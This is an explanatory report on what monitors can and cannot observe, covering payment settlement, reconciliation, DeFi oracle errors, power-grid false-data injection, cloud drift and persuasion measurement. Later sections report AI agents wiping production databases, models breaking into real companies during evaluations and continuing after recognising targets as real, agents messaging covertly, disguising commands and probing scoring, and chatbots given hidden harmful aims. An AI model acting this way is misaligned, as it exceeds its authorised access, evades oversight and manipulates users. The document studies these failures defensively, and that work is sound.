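When a firm pays by card, the shop sends the card details through a network such as Mastercard to the firm's bank. The bank checks that the card is valid and the account can cover the purchase, then approves or declines it. No money has moved yet. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, describes what follows for US payments authorised by signature:

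| Stage | What happens | Who has a record | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The buyer's bank approves the payment | The buyer's bank and the shop | Within seconds |
| Pending | The bank holds the amount, and the shop stores the payment in a batch | The buyer's bank and the shop | Usually up to a day, longer for some small shops |
| Cleared | The shop's bank sends the details to the buyer's bank through the network | Both banks and the network | Some hours after authorisation |
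| Settled | The banks pay the net total of many customers' payments | Both banks and the network | Mostly within hours of a daily cutoff |
| Posted | The buyer's bank drops the hold and charges the account | The buyer and the buyer's bank | After settlement |
| Reversed | The shop gives a refund, or the buyer wins a dispute | The buyer, the shop, both banks and the network | Any time up to the network's deadline |

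A monitor with access to the firm's account can read pending and posted charges, but not the settlement between banks. Settlement records would not help much, because each bank pays or receives one net sum for many customers.

The order of the stages can also differ. The Federal Reserve's *Unpacking clearing and settlement* explains that in some faster payment systems, the recipient can spend the money almost immediately, although the banks settle later. If the paying bank fails before they settle, the receiving bank bears the loss, because the system's rules require it to pay its customer regardless. A payroll monitor can therefore ignore interbank settlement for these payments, since it doesn't change how much the firm can spend.

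A monitor must account for pending charges, which have been authorised but not yet settled. Mastercard estimates its exposure to failing banks by multiplying average daily volume by the average number of days between authorisation and settlement. According to Herbst-Murphy, this came to about $38 billion in 2012.

### Posted money that can leave again

*A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer. A transfer is provisional if at least one party can still revoke it. A bank statement entry may not show how long someone can still take the money back.

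Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It* gives an example from the ACH network, which carries direct debits and bank transfers in the United States. A gym takes $50 from a consumer's account on the seventh of each month from January to June, without authorisation. The consumer notices on 5 July, and their bank can return every debit that settled within the previous 60 days. That covers May and June, so the gym or its bank loses $100. By then, a monitor on the gym's account would have shown the May payment as posted for 59 days.

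The gym could also lose money from the older debits. Under Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims*, the consumer's bank can claim against the gym's bank for unauthorised debits that settled within the past two years, and the gym's bank may try to recover the money from the gym. Card payments carry a similar risk because buyers can dispute a charge, for example if the goods never arrived. Herbst-Murphy cites an estimate that such disputes reversed about 0.5% of US card spending in 2008, or $15 billion.

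According to *Payments Hot Tip* (2024), a firm that sends an erroneous ACH payment must get its reversal to the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement. If an agent pays the wrong supplier and the firm checks its accounts only once a month, the firm will often find the error too late to reverse the payment this way.

### Payroll and the money already committed

Suppose a firm owes 100,000 in wages on Friday. Its posted balance is 130,000, and 50,000 of approved charges are pending. The invariant "posted balance at least 100,000" holds, so the monitor returns "satisfied". Once the charges post, the balance will be 80,000, which is 20,000 short of the wages.

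Banks generally keep a second balance that can reveal the problem. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, distinguishes the ledger balance, which counts only settled transactions, from the available balance, which also reflects authorised charges (*Supervisory Guidance on Charging Overdraft Fees for Authorize Positive, Settle Negative Transactions*, 2023). If the bank has placed holds for all 50,000, the available balance is 80,000 and a monitor that reads it will detect the violation.

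The designer still needs to know how the bank calculates the available balance. The FDIC's definition includes pending deposits, whereas another US regulator, the OCC (2023), says the available balance excludes recent deposits that have not cleared. A customer's cheque for 25,000 could therefore make the invariant appear to hold at one bank and fail at another.

Checking the available balance when a charge is authorised does not ensure that the account can cover the charge at settlement, because other transactions can reduce the balance in between. The FDIC's guidance addresses cases in which banks approved a purchase against a positive balance and then charged an overdraft fee when it settled against a negative one. The FDIC found some of these practices unfair, partly because customers could not reasonably avoid the fees. It also encourages banks to find out whether their systems can track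 such transactions, so a firm should not assume that its bank can supply records of them.

The available balance also omits payments the bank does not know about. Perhaps only 20,000 of the 50,000 in approved charges are card purchases on which the bank has placed a hold. The other 30,000 are supplier invoices that a manager has approved in the firm's accounting software for payment on Thursday. The available balance is then 110,000, and an invariant stated over it holds even though the firm will miss payroll.

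A better invariant subtracts every known commitment that falls due by payday:

uncommitted cash = posted balance − authorised charges − approved payments not yet sent − other sums due by payday.

The invariant requires uncommitted cash to be at least the wages due. Uncommitted cash is 130,000 − 20,000 − 30,000 − 0 = 80,000, which is less than the wages due, so the monitor returns "violated". A charge should stay in the calculation until it posts or someone cancels it. Herbst-Murphy notes that Mastercard's rules oblige the buyer's bank to honour a charge that a shop submits late, as long as the account is open and in good standing.

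The numbers must also describe the same moment. Suppose the monitor reads a posted balance of 130,000 from the bank just before the 30,000 in supplier payments is sent and posted, then reads the accounting software, which no longer lists those payments as unsent. The monitor calculates 130,000 − 20,000 = 110,000 and returns "satisfied", although both readings were correct when it took them. If it reads the accounting software first and the bank second, it subtracts 30,000 that the bank has already deducted and gets 50,000. Giving each payment an identifier that appears in both records lets the monitor detect a payment counted twice. To find a payment missing from both readings, the monitor must also keep a record of the payments it saw earlier or read the bank again.

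### Commitments outside payment records

Even this invariant covers only commitments that someone has recorded in a system the monitor reads. An agent might order equipment for 15,000 by email. The firm may then owe the money as soon as the supplier accepts, weeks before an invoice arrives. During that time, the bank has no record of the purchase, and neither does the accounting software unless someone enters the order.

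Guarantees are harder to express as a number. Suppose the firm has promised to repay a sister company's loan of 60,000 if that company fails. The firm owes nothing yet, but it might owe the whole amount at short notice. Subtracting 60,000 every week would probably block many harmless payments, while subtracting nothing would ignore the risk.

For a disputed bill, the monitor can calculate both outcomes. If uncommitted cash is 105,000 and a supplier claims another 10,000 that the firm refuses to pay, the true figure is either 95,000 or 105,000. With wages of 100,000, the monitor should return "undecided" until someone resolves the dispute or the firm sets the money aside. An account at another bank can cause errors in either direction, because it may hold savings that could cover the wages or a debt that the firm must repay before Friday.

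A monitor can observe some of these commitments earlier if the firm uses payment mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy, for how much and until when. With a mandate, the monitor can check whether a payment matches a person's instruction, which a bank's approval does not show. The monitor could also reserve the full limit of each open mandate. If the agent had a mandate to spend up to 15,000 on equipment, the monitor would subtract that amount from the available funds before the agent sent its first email.

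However, the firm may be unable to afford a purchase that a mandate permits. Two managers could each sign a valid mandate for 15,000 when only one purchase would leave enough to pay wages. The reserve also fails if the agent can commit the firm without a mandate, which an agent with an email account may be able to do.

A test can also substitute a state that is easier to observe for the one the invariant is about. Pandya and colleagues defined failure as a bank balance below the user's living costs, but the guardrail in their shopping task checked only the cart total against the $50 budget. A $45 cart passes whether the user has $5,000 in the bank or $20. The budget keeps enough in the bank for living costs only if whoever set it knew the balance and the other payments due that month.

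### Reconciliation and double-entry bookkeeping

Accountants have long used consistency checks to find errors in financial records. In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction appears as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. If the firm pays an electricity bill of 5,400, the bookkeeper credits cash and debits electricity costs by that amount. If the bookkeeper types 4,500 on one side, the totals differ by 900, which reveals the error.

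The totals still agree if someone types 4,500 on both sides, uses the wrong expense account or leaves out the transaction altogether. Finding those errors requires other evidence. Reconciliation, in the CPMI's definition, is a procedure to verify that two sets of records from two different entities match. For a bank account, it works as follows:

1. Software pairs each entry in the firm's cash account with a line on the bank's list, using the amount, date and reference.
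2. It sets the pairs aside and lists whatever remains on either side.
3. A person or program explains each remaining item as a delay or corrects it as an error.

In the payroll example, the bank shows a balance of 130,000 and the firm's cash account shows 110,025. The firm has recorded 20,000 in card purchases that the bank has not yet posted, and the bank has charged a fee of 25 that the firm has not yet recorded. After these adjustments, both balances are 110,000 and the records match. But neither balance includes the 30,000 in unpaid supplier invoices, so a successful reconciliation does not establish that the firm can pay its staff.

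Reconciling the firm's books with the bank's list of payments can reveal a payment that a colleague made by hand, a payment that an agent claimed but never made, or a duplicate after a tool error. Card issuers similarly compare each cleared charge with the authorisation on file. The check depends on the two records being independent. If an agent keeps the books and also prepares the file presented as the bank's list, a match is weak evidence, so the monitor should get the list directly from the bank.

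Neither check establishes that an obligation is genuine. Suppose an agent accepts a fictitious consulting invoice for 12,000. The accounting software debits consulting costs and credits the amount owed to suppliers, then debits the amount owed and credits cash when the firm pays. Debits equal credits, and the payment matches a line on the bank's list because 12,000 left the account. To find the fraud, someone has to check whether the consultant did any work, for example by requiring confirmation from the employee who was supposed to receive the consultant's report. That confirmation would still not show whether the firm had agreed to a ruinous price for real work.

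### Blockchain contracts and outside prices

Public blockchains are close to ideal for a monitor because anyone can read every balance and transfer in a shared ledger. Some hold smart contracts, programs that move assets automatically when a condition is met. The ledger does not contain facts about the outside world, so contracts that need such facts get them from services called oracles.

*The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a contract between two developers that pays out depending on the temperature in a city. If one developer bribes the oracle to report a false temperature, the contract pays the wrong person. Every step on the ledger is visible and follows the rules, but an observer would need an independent temperature reading from the city to discover the error. Once the false reading is on the blockchain, no one can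 correct it, and a contract written to pay daily for a year would go on paying.

In decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts take over the work of banks and brokers, the outside fact is often a price. A borrower deposits one asset as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral's value falls too low relative to the loan, the contract lets other people liquidate the loan by repaying the debt and taking the collateral. Duley and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which someone briefly pushed up the price of Dai, a token meant to hold a stable value, and triggered liquidations of about $89 million on the lending platform Compound. They also cite a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which cost DeFi platforms $403.2 million.

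A price feed can fail without an attacker. In February 2026, the lending platform Moonwell changed how it valued cbETH, a token that represents a holding of the cryptocurrency ether. To get a dollar price, the software should multiply the ratio of ether to cbETH by the dollar price of ether. According to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026), the new configuration used only the ratio, so Moonwell valued each token at about $1 instead of roughly $2,200. The ratio may well have been accurate, but the contract treated it as a price in dollars.

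Automated traders then seized 1,096.317 cbETH. The tokens were worth about $2.4 million at the market price and about $1,200 at a price of $1.12 each. Moonwell was left with nearly $1.8 million in bad debt, loans that the remaining collateral did not cover. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that the platform had already incurred almost $3.7 million in bad debt in November 2025, when it mispriced a different asset.

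The evidence on AI's role is weaker than the evidence on the loss. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the faulty code partly to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, but an AI system wrote that summary. Web3 Is Going Just Great reports only that an AI tool developed at least part of the code changes. Moonwell's governance process had approved the new configuration, so the model was not the only cause of the failure.

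A monitor that read only Moonwell's ledger and its configured price would have found that each liquidation followed the rules. A second, independent price or a limit on sudden changes would have exposed the error, since the recorded price was more than 99.9% below the market price. But such a limit can also reject a correct price during a real crash, when a lender most needs current values. Using several oracles makes it harder for one bad source to cause a loss, but Duley and colleagues point out that it adds complexity and slows transactions. If the oracles all take their prices from the same exchange, they will also repeat any distortion there.

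CoinDesk reports that after the error was detected, Moonwell cut its limits within minutes, but that correcting the price required a vote and a five-day delay.

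## What a monitor can observe of digital and physical infrastructure

Like Moonwell's price feed, instruments on valves, power lines and servers can mislead by accurately reporting something other than what their readers assume. A valve's commanded state is the position a person or program told it to take, its reported state is the position an instrument or status page displays, and its actual state is the position it is in. An invariant over the process state concerns only the actual state.

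### A light that showed the command

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened as designed when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but did not close when the pressure fell. An indicator light in the control room showed that the signal to close had been sent, and the operators concluded that the valve was closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Because the operators also thought the system was filling with water, they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered and severely damaged.

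The same valve had stuck open a year earlier. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the plant installed the light after that incident, but the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The reading was therefore the same whether the valve had closed or had jammed open after the signal. A sensor that measured the valve's position would have distinguished the two cases.

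Other instruments showed evidence of the leak, but the operators did not heed it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. A temporary data recorder that the reactor's supplier had left in place after the plant's start-up preserved a lot of information useful for analysing the accident afterwards.

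If an AI agent asks a cloud provider to close a network port, the reply "request accepted" confirms only that the provider accepted the command, not that the port is closed. A monitor could verify the closure independently by checking the port's current setting or, better, by trying to connect to it.

### Comparing meters on a power grid

Grid operators can't measure every quantity they need, and their meters make small errors. They therefore use state estimation, which calculates the most likely state of the grid from many readings at once. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives the linear version:

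z = Hx + e.

Here x holds the n unknown quantities, such as the voltage at each point where power lines meet. The vector z holds the m readings, the matrix H relates the readings to the unknowns through physical laws, and e holds the meters' errors. The readings determine x only if H has rank n. This is the rank test for observability applied to a single moment. With too few readings, the software described in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System* (2015) divides the grid into "observable islands". A monitor could then give verdicts for invariants within an island and return "undecided" for the others.

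The usual estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z,

where R contains the variance of each meter's error, so that accurate meters count for more. To check for bad data, the software calculates what each meter should have read if the estimate were right and subtracts this from the actual reading. The differences are the residuals, r = z − Hx̂. If their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, exceeds a threshold, the software flags the readings as bad. As *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System* (2013) points out, this test assumes that errors are random and unstructured.

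An example with two meters on one power line shows why that assumption matters. Suppose the invariant limits the line to 105 megawatts, but the line is carrying 110. The meters are equally accurate, so the estimate is the average of their readings. The software flags the readings if the size of the residuals exceeds 5.

| Error | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
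| None | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 and 0 | Violation detected |
| A reads 20 too low | 90 | 110 | 100 | −10 and +10 | Readings flagged |
| Both read 20 too low | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 and 0 | Violation missed |
| A reads 20 too low, B 20 too high | 90 | 130 | 110 | −20 and +20 | Readings flagged, although the estimate is right |

The residuals measure how far the meters disagree, not how far the estimate is from the truth. If a technician calibrated both meters against the same faulty instrument, both have the same error and the test does not detect it.

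The same holds for any number of meters. Suppose the errors have the form Hc, meaning that they change every reading exactly as a real change of c in the grid's state would. The readings become z + Hc. Substituting this into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

The estimate is now wrong by an additional c, but the residuals are the same as before, so the test cannot detect errors of this form. When there are exactly as many independent readings as unknowns, the test cannot detect any error, because some state fits any set of readings perfectly. For example, if meter A were the only meter on the line, the residual would always be zero.

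Extra meters help because an error must then affect more readings consistently to stay hidden. But they don't always reveal which reading is wrong. If a third meter correctly reads 110 while A and B both read 90, the average is 96.7, and a program that discards the reading with the largest residual would discard the only correct one.

The limit also holds for real grids, which follow nonlinear equations. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes false readings that match another possible state of the grid, such as one in which some of the load has moved between locations while the total stays the same. The residual test cannot distinguish these readings from true readings of that other state. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) extends the point to more elaborate detectors that judge measurements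 by their residual or reconstruction errors.

A wrong estimate does not always cause damage. The 2020 paper argues that N-1 reliability, which means running a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component, makes it difficult for false readings to have physical consequences. This spare margin protects the grid even when the monitor is wrong, as long as the error is small enough to stay within the margin.

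### Declared and live configuration

Engineers often manage cloud systems through files that declare which servers, databases and network rules should exist. A tool reads the files and changes the system to match them. The live configuration is what exists at the cloud provider, and drift is any difference between it and the files. For example, an engineer might open a network port by hand during an outage and forget to close it. A monitor that reads only the files would report the port as closed, so detecting that it is open requires querying the provider for the current settings.

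Terraform, a widely used tool of this kind, also keeps a state file, which lists the live resources it manages. In February 2026, a missing state file led to the loss of a production system. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent had advised him to keep the site separate from the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform, but he added it to that setup because sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

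The system was lost in these steps:

1. Grigorev had switched to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and planned to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
2. He told the agent to identify the duplicates through AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those.
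3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent could not finish the clean-up with AWS's tool and switched to Terraform's "destroy" command. It reasoned that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. The state file now listed the production system, so the command deleted the database, the network and the servers behind the course platform.

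Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but the loss also required the old state file to be back in place before "destroy" ran. The command would have removed only the duplicates if it had used the state file that listed only them, but it used the older file, which correctly described the production system, and removed that system. A monitor that reads only the command cannot distinguish these cases. It would have to read the state file immediately before the command runs and compare the listed resources with the ones the engineer wants to delete.

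Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes the accident as a chain of individually reasonable decisions. The agent's stated reason for its final step was sound in general, and Grigorev writes that it seemed logical to him, so he let the agent proceed.

Sharing one setup had also created a hidden dependency. A hidden dependency exists when one component relies on another, or can fail with it, and the link doesn't appear in any record the monitor reads. The website and the course platform had different purposes and users, but one command could delete both. A monitor that checked only the new website's resources would not have covered the course database.

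Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop, and he now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. Shared storage prevents two computers from using different state files, but drift can still occur if someone changes a live resource by hand.

### Whether a backup restores

After the deletion, Grigorev looked for the backup that AWS made at two o'clock every morning. The event log showed that the latest one had been created on schedule, but the list of available backups was empty, and the log entry did not lead to a backup. AWS support confirmed that the request that deleted the database had also deleted its automatic backups. They then found a copy on their side that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

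The log correctly recorded that AWS had created a backup, but a monitor would have been wrong to infer that the backup was still available. The empty list correctly showed that Grigorev had no usable backup, although a copy still existed. The relevant invariant for recovery is that the firm can restore a recent copy within an acceptable time, and neither record establishes that.

Backups at the startup PocketOS also had a hidden dependency on the database they were meant to protect. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, they sat on the same storage volume as the live data, and one delete call wiped both. A monitor that counted copies would have found several in each case, although a single command could remove them all.

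Grigorev now tests his backups by restoring them. About an hour after each nightly backup, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then runs a query that counts the rows in one table. If the query succeeds, the program stops the new database, keeps it as a spare and deletes the previous day's spare. He also keeps separate backups outside Terraform's control.

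This test provides much better evidence than a log entry, because a backup that cannot be restored fails it. It still misses some errors. If the count only has to return a number, an empty table passes, and so does a database in which a different table is damaged. Comparing the row counts of all tables with those of the live database would catch more errors, but if someone has corrupted the live data, the backup may contain the same corruption. The result also applies only to the backup that was tested. If someone deleted tonight's backup tomorrow morning, the monitor would not find out until the next test.

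### Isolation in Anthropic's evaluations

AI laboratories use environments that are supposed to be cut off from the outside world to test whether their models can break into computer systems. The invariant "this environment is isolated" is stated over the process state and requires that no usable path lead out of the environment, but it turned out to be false at two laboratories in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environments. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

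The prompt was a declaration, like the settings in a configuration file, and it gave the models a false process model. They mostly treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way to rejecting it. A newer research model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

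The transcripts contained evidence that the isolation had failed, but nobody had checked them for it. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident two days earlier, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs, at least 12 weeks after the earliest ones occurred. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

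The six runs are only those that ended in a break-in, so they do not show how often the isolation failed. An open connection is a hazard even if the model never uses it. A monitor that detects only break-ins catches the loss but misses every run in which the connection was open and the model just solved the exercise. Anthropic writes that checking all paths to the internet before the evaluations and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

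### Isolation at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and, in most settings, no contact with one another, but they could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, which had limited internet access.

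This shared service was a hidden dependency between environments that were supposed to be separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI together with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents "meant to be isolated from one another" exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, mainly to try to learn how the evaluation scored their answers. The investigators understood that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating.

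OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, records several earlier signs that the isolation had failed:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors observed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert reported unusual network scanning, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
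| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, with no known link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

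Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June supports the criticism most strongly, because responders had already identified the message board and the evaluation behind it. The monitor worked in that case, but the response to its verdict failed. The May observation shows a different problem, since one team had information that the people making decisions in July lacked.

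Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, nine days after agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the two companies established the connection by comparing records. By then, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service.

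The records of the incident are incomplete. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which missed a small share of the agents' activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised their own commands on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents are therefore estimates, and a monitor that relied on the agents' transcripts would sometimes have read a false account of what they did.

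### Testing for isolation

One successful connection to the outside proves that an environment is not isolated, but a failed attempt shows only that one path was closed at that moment. There may be very many other paths. To return "satisfied", a monitor would need a complete list of the services the environment can reach and a reason to think that none of them forwards traffic to the outside. This is easier when there are fewer services. An environment with no network connection would have had no package service to exploit, but the agents could not have installed packages either.

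A passing test result can also become outdated. OpenAI argues in its technical report that establishing an invariant once is not enough, because production environments change quickly and several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. It recommends having AI agents continuously try to break the invariants. These agents can find gaps that nobody listed in advance, but their failure to break out is informative only if they are at least as capable and persistent as the models being contained. A fixed list of tests is even weaker. On 7 July, a test that tried only the routes OpenAI had just blocked would presumably have passed, but the next day agents reached the internet through a previously unknown weakness.

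## Measuring whether an AI agent has changed someone's beliefs

A monitor cannot check a person's beliefs directly, the way it can test whether a network port is open by trying to connect to it or get a balance by asking a bank. It receives the text of a conversation, and learning more requires asking the person or watching what they do.

Suppose a firm sets the invariant that its assistant must not make customers more favourable to risky investments. A customer asks whether to start investing, reads the assistant's case for risky shares and replies "That makes sense, thanks." One customer might write this because the argument convinced them, and another because they want to end the chat. The assistant violated the invariant only in the first case, but the transcripts are identical, so a monitor that sees only the transcript cannot tell whether a violation occurred.

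Even when a customer's belief is known to have changed, the agent might not have caused the change, since the customer could have changed their mind just by thinking about the question. Attributing the change to the agent would require knowing what the same customer would have believed without the conversation, which nobody can observe. Experimenters instead randomly assign people to talk to the AI or do something else, and compare the averages of the two groups.

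### Belief shift, confidence shift, strengthening and reversal

Researchers often ask people to rate a statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), before and after an interaction. If the ratings are b₀ and b₁, then

belief shift = b₁ − b₀.

A separate question can ask people how confident they are in their belief, again from 0 to 100, before and after they interact with the agent. The confidence shift is the difference between the two answers. A belief strengthens if the belief rating moves further from 50 on the same side, and reverses if it crosses 50.

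| Rating before | Rating after | Belief shift | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | +20 | Strengthening |
| 40 | 60 | +20 | Reversal |
| 10 | 30 | +20 | Weakening, without a reversal |
| 49 | 51 | +2 | Reversal |

An invariant that forbids reversals would permit a change from 60 to 80 but forbid the much smaller change from 49 to 51. An invariant on belief shift alone would not be violated if a customer's rating stayed at 60 while their confidence rose from 30 to 90, although the customer may now be more willing to act.

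In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how often each kind of change occurs. They showed 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, to each of 304 people in the United States. Participants rated each claim before and after reading an AI-written response. The responses varied in how much detail they gave, such as citations and statistics, and sounded hesitant, neutral or emphatic. To measure movement towards the AI's position, Wu and colleagues multiplied the belief shift by 1 if the AI supported the claim and by −1 if it opposed it.

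Participants reversed their view to match the AI's in 21.0% of trials. In another 37.7% they moved towards the AI's view without changing sides, so a monitor that counted only reversals would miss almost two-thirds of the trials in which beliefs moved towards the AI's view. The average shift was 10.6 points for hesitant responses, 15.6 for neutral ones and 13.2 for emphatic ones. Emphatic responses did not cause significantly more reversals than hesitant ones, despite the larger average shift. More detailed responses also increased the shift.

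The direction of a belief shift can be misleading too. In 9.8% of trials, participants misread which side the AI was on. They moved against its actual position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the others. A monitor that takes the AI's position from the text would count participants who moved against it as resisting the AI, although some may have been moving toward the position they thought it held.

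### The PUPPET experiment

Wu's participants read single responses. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied whole conversations in which the AI could have a hidden aim. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain for a dataset called PUPPET. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and answered questions about their background, personality and values.
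2. They rated a related statement, and their confidence in that rating, from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.
3. They exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with GPT-4o.
4. They gave both ratings again, and the researchers then told them about any hidden aim.

Shen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six conditions. GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user in two conditions, a hidden aim that was beneficial in two, and no hidden aim in the other two. In each pair, GPT-4o adapted its messages to the user's profile in one condition and kept them generic in the other. One harmful aim was to make a lonely user depend on the chatbot.

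Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, and the standard deviation of the shifts was 22.4. The median shift was close to zero, so many people hardly moved while others moved a lot. The odds of shifting towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the AI had a harmful aim. In a smaller repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ratings moved by an average of 15.8 points.

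Some of this movement probably isn't due to persuasion. People rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, and an average change that ignores direction includes this inconsistency.

### Manipulative language and the size of the shift

A monitor might look for manipulative language as a possible sign that someone's beliefs have changed. Shen and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations with prompts from earlier work on detecting deception, manipulation and persuasion. They then compared the scores with how much each participant's beliefs shifted.

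Almost none of the scores tracked belief change. A general 1-to-5 rating of persuasiveness did best, with a rank correlation of ρ = 0.137, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures put the conversations in the same order. The other eight had correlations between −0.049 and 0.039, none statistically significant. Shen and colleagues stress that the detectors may still do their intended job, because text can be manipulative without persuading anyone.

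The labels are also uncertain. When two trained people labelled the tactic in each of 98 messages, they chose the same label for only 55.1%, so a detector that perfectly reproduced one person's labels would often differ from the other's.

Asking a model to predict the shift directly worked better. Four models received the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at r = 0.38 to 0.46, with typical errors of 20 to 22 points. GPT-4o did best. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores hardly improved the predictions.

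Part of this success may come from the first rating rather than the conversation. Someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up, so a model can predict the direction of change without the conversation. A monitor of a deployed assistant usually has no first rating. The relevant belief may also be unknown, whereas Shen and colleagues had written a statement to match each hidden aim. If an assistant quietly promotes a paid mental-health app, a survey about risky investments will miss any shift in belief about the app.

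### What a correlation of 0.46 means for an alarm

A correlation of 0.46 means that the predictions explain about 21% of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Predicting the average shift for everyone would have given a typical error of 22.4 points, and GPT-4o's predictions reduced that error by only about a tenth.

Suppose a monitor with errors of this size estimates the belief shift in 1,000 conversations. The true shift is 20 points in 50 of them and zero in the other 950. Assume each estimate is the true shift plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimate is at least 20.

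- In the 50 conversations with a real shift, the estimates centre on 20. Half of them reach the threshold, which gives 25 correct alarms and 25 misses.
- In the other 950, an estimate reaches 20 only if the error is at least one standard deviation above zero. This has a probability of 15.9%, which gives about 151 false alarms.

Only one alarm in seven is correct. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other:

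| Alarm threshold | Correct alarms | Missed shifts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 15 | 293 |
| 20 points | 25 | 25 | 151 |
| 40 points | 8 | 42 | 22 |

If the errors were half as large, a threshold of 20 would still catch 25 real shifts, but false alarms would fall from 151 to 22.

The error model is a simplification, and the numbers are not results from PUPPET. Real shifts come in all sizes, and errors need not be normal or equally large for everyone. The model may also overstate how well the monitor performs. A predictor designed to keep its errors small will give estimates close to the average when it has little information, so it will tend to underestimate large shifts and could miss more than half of them.

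### Manipulative cues and a baseline without AI

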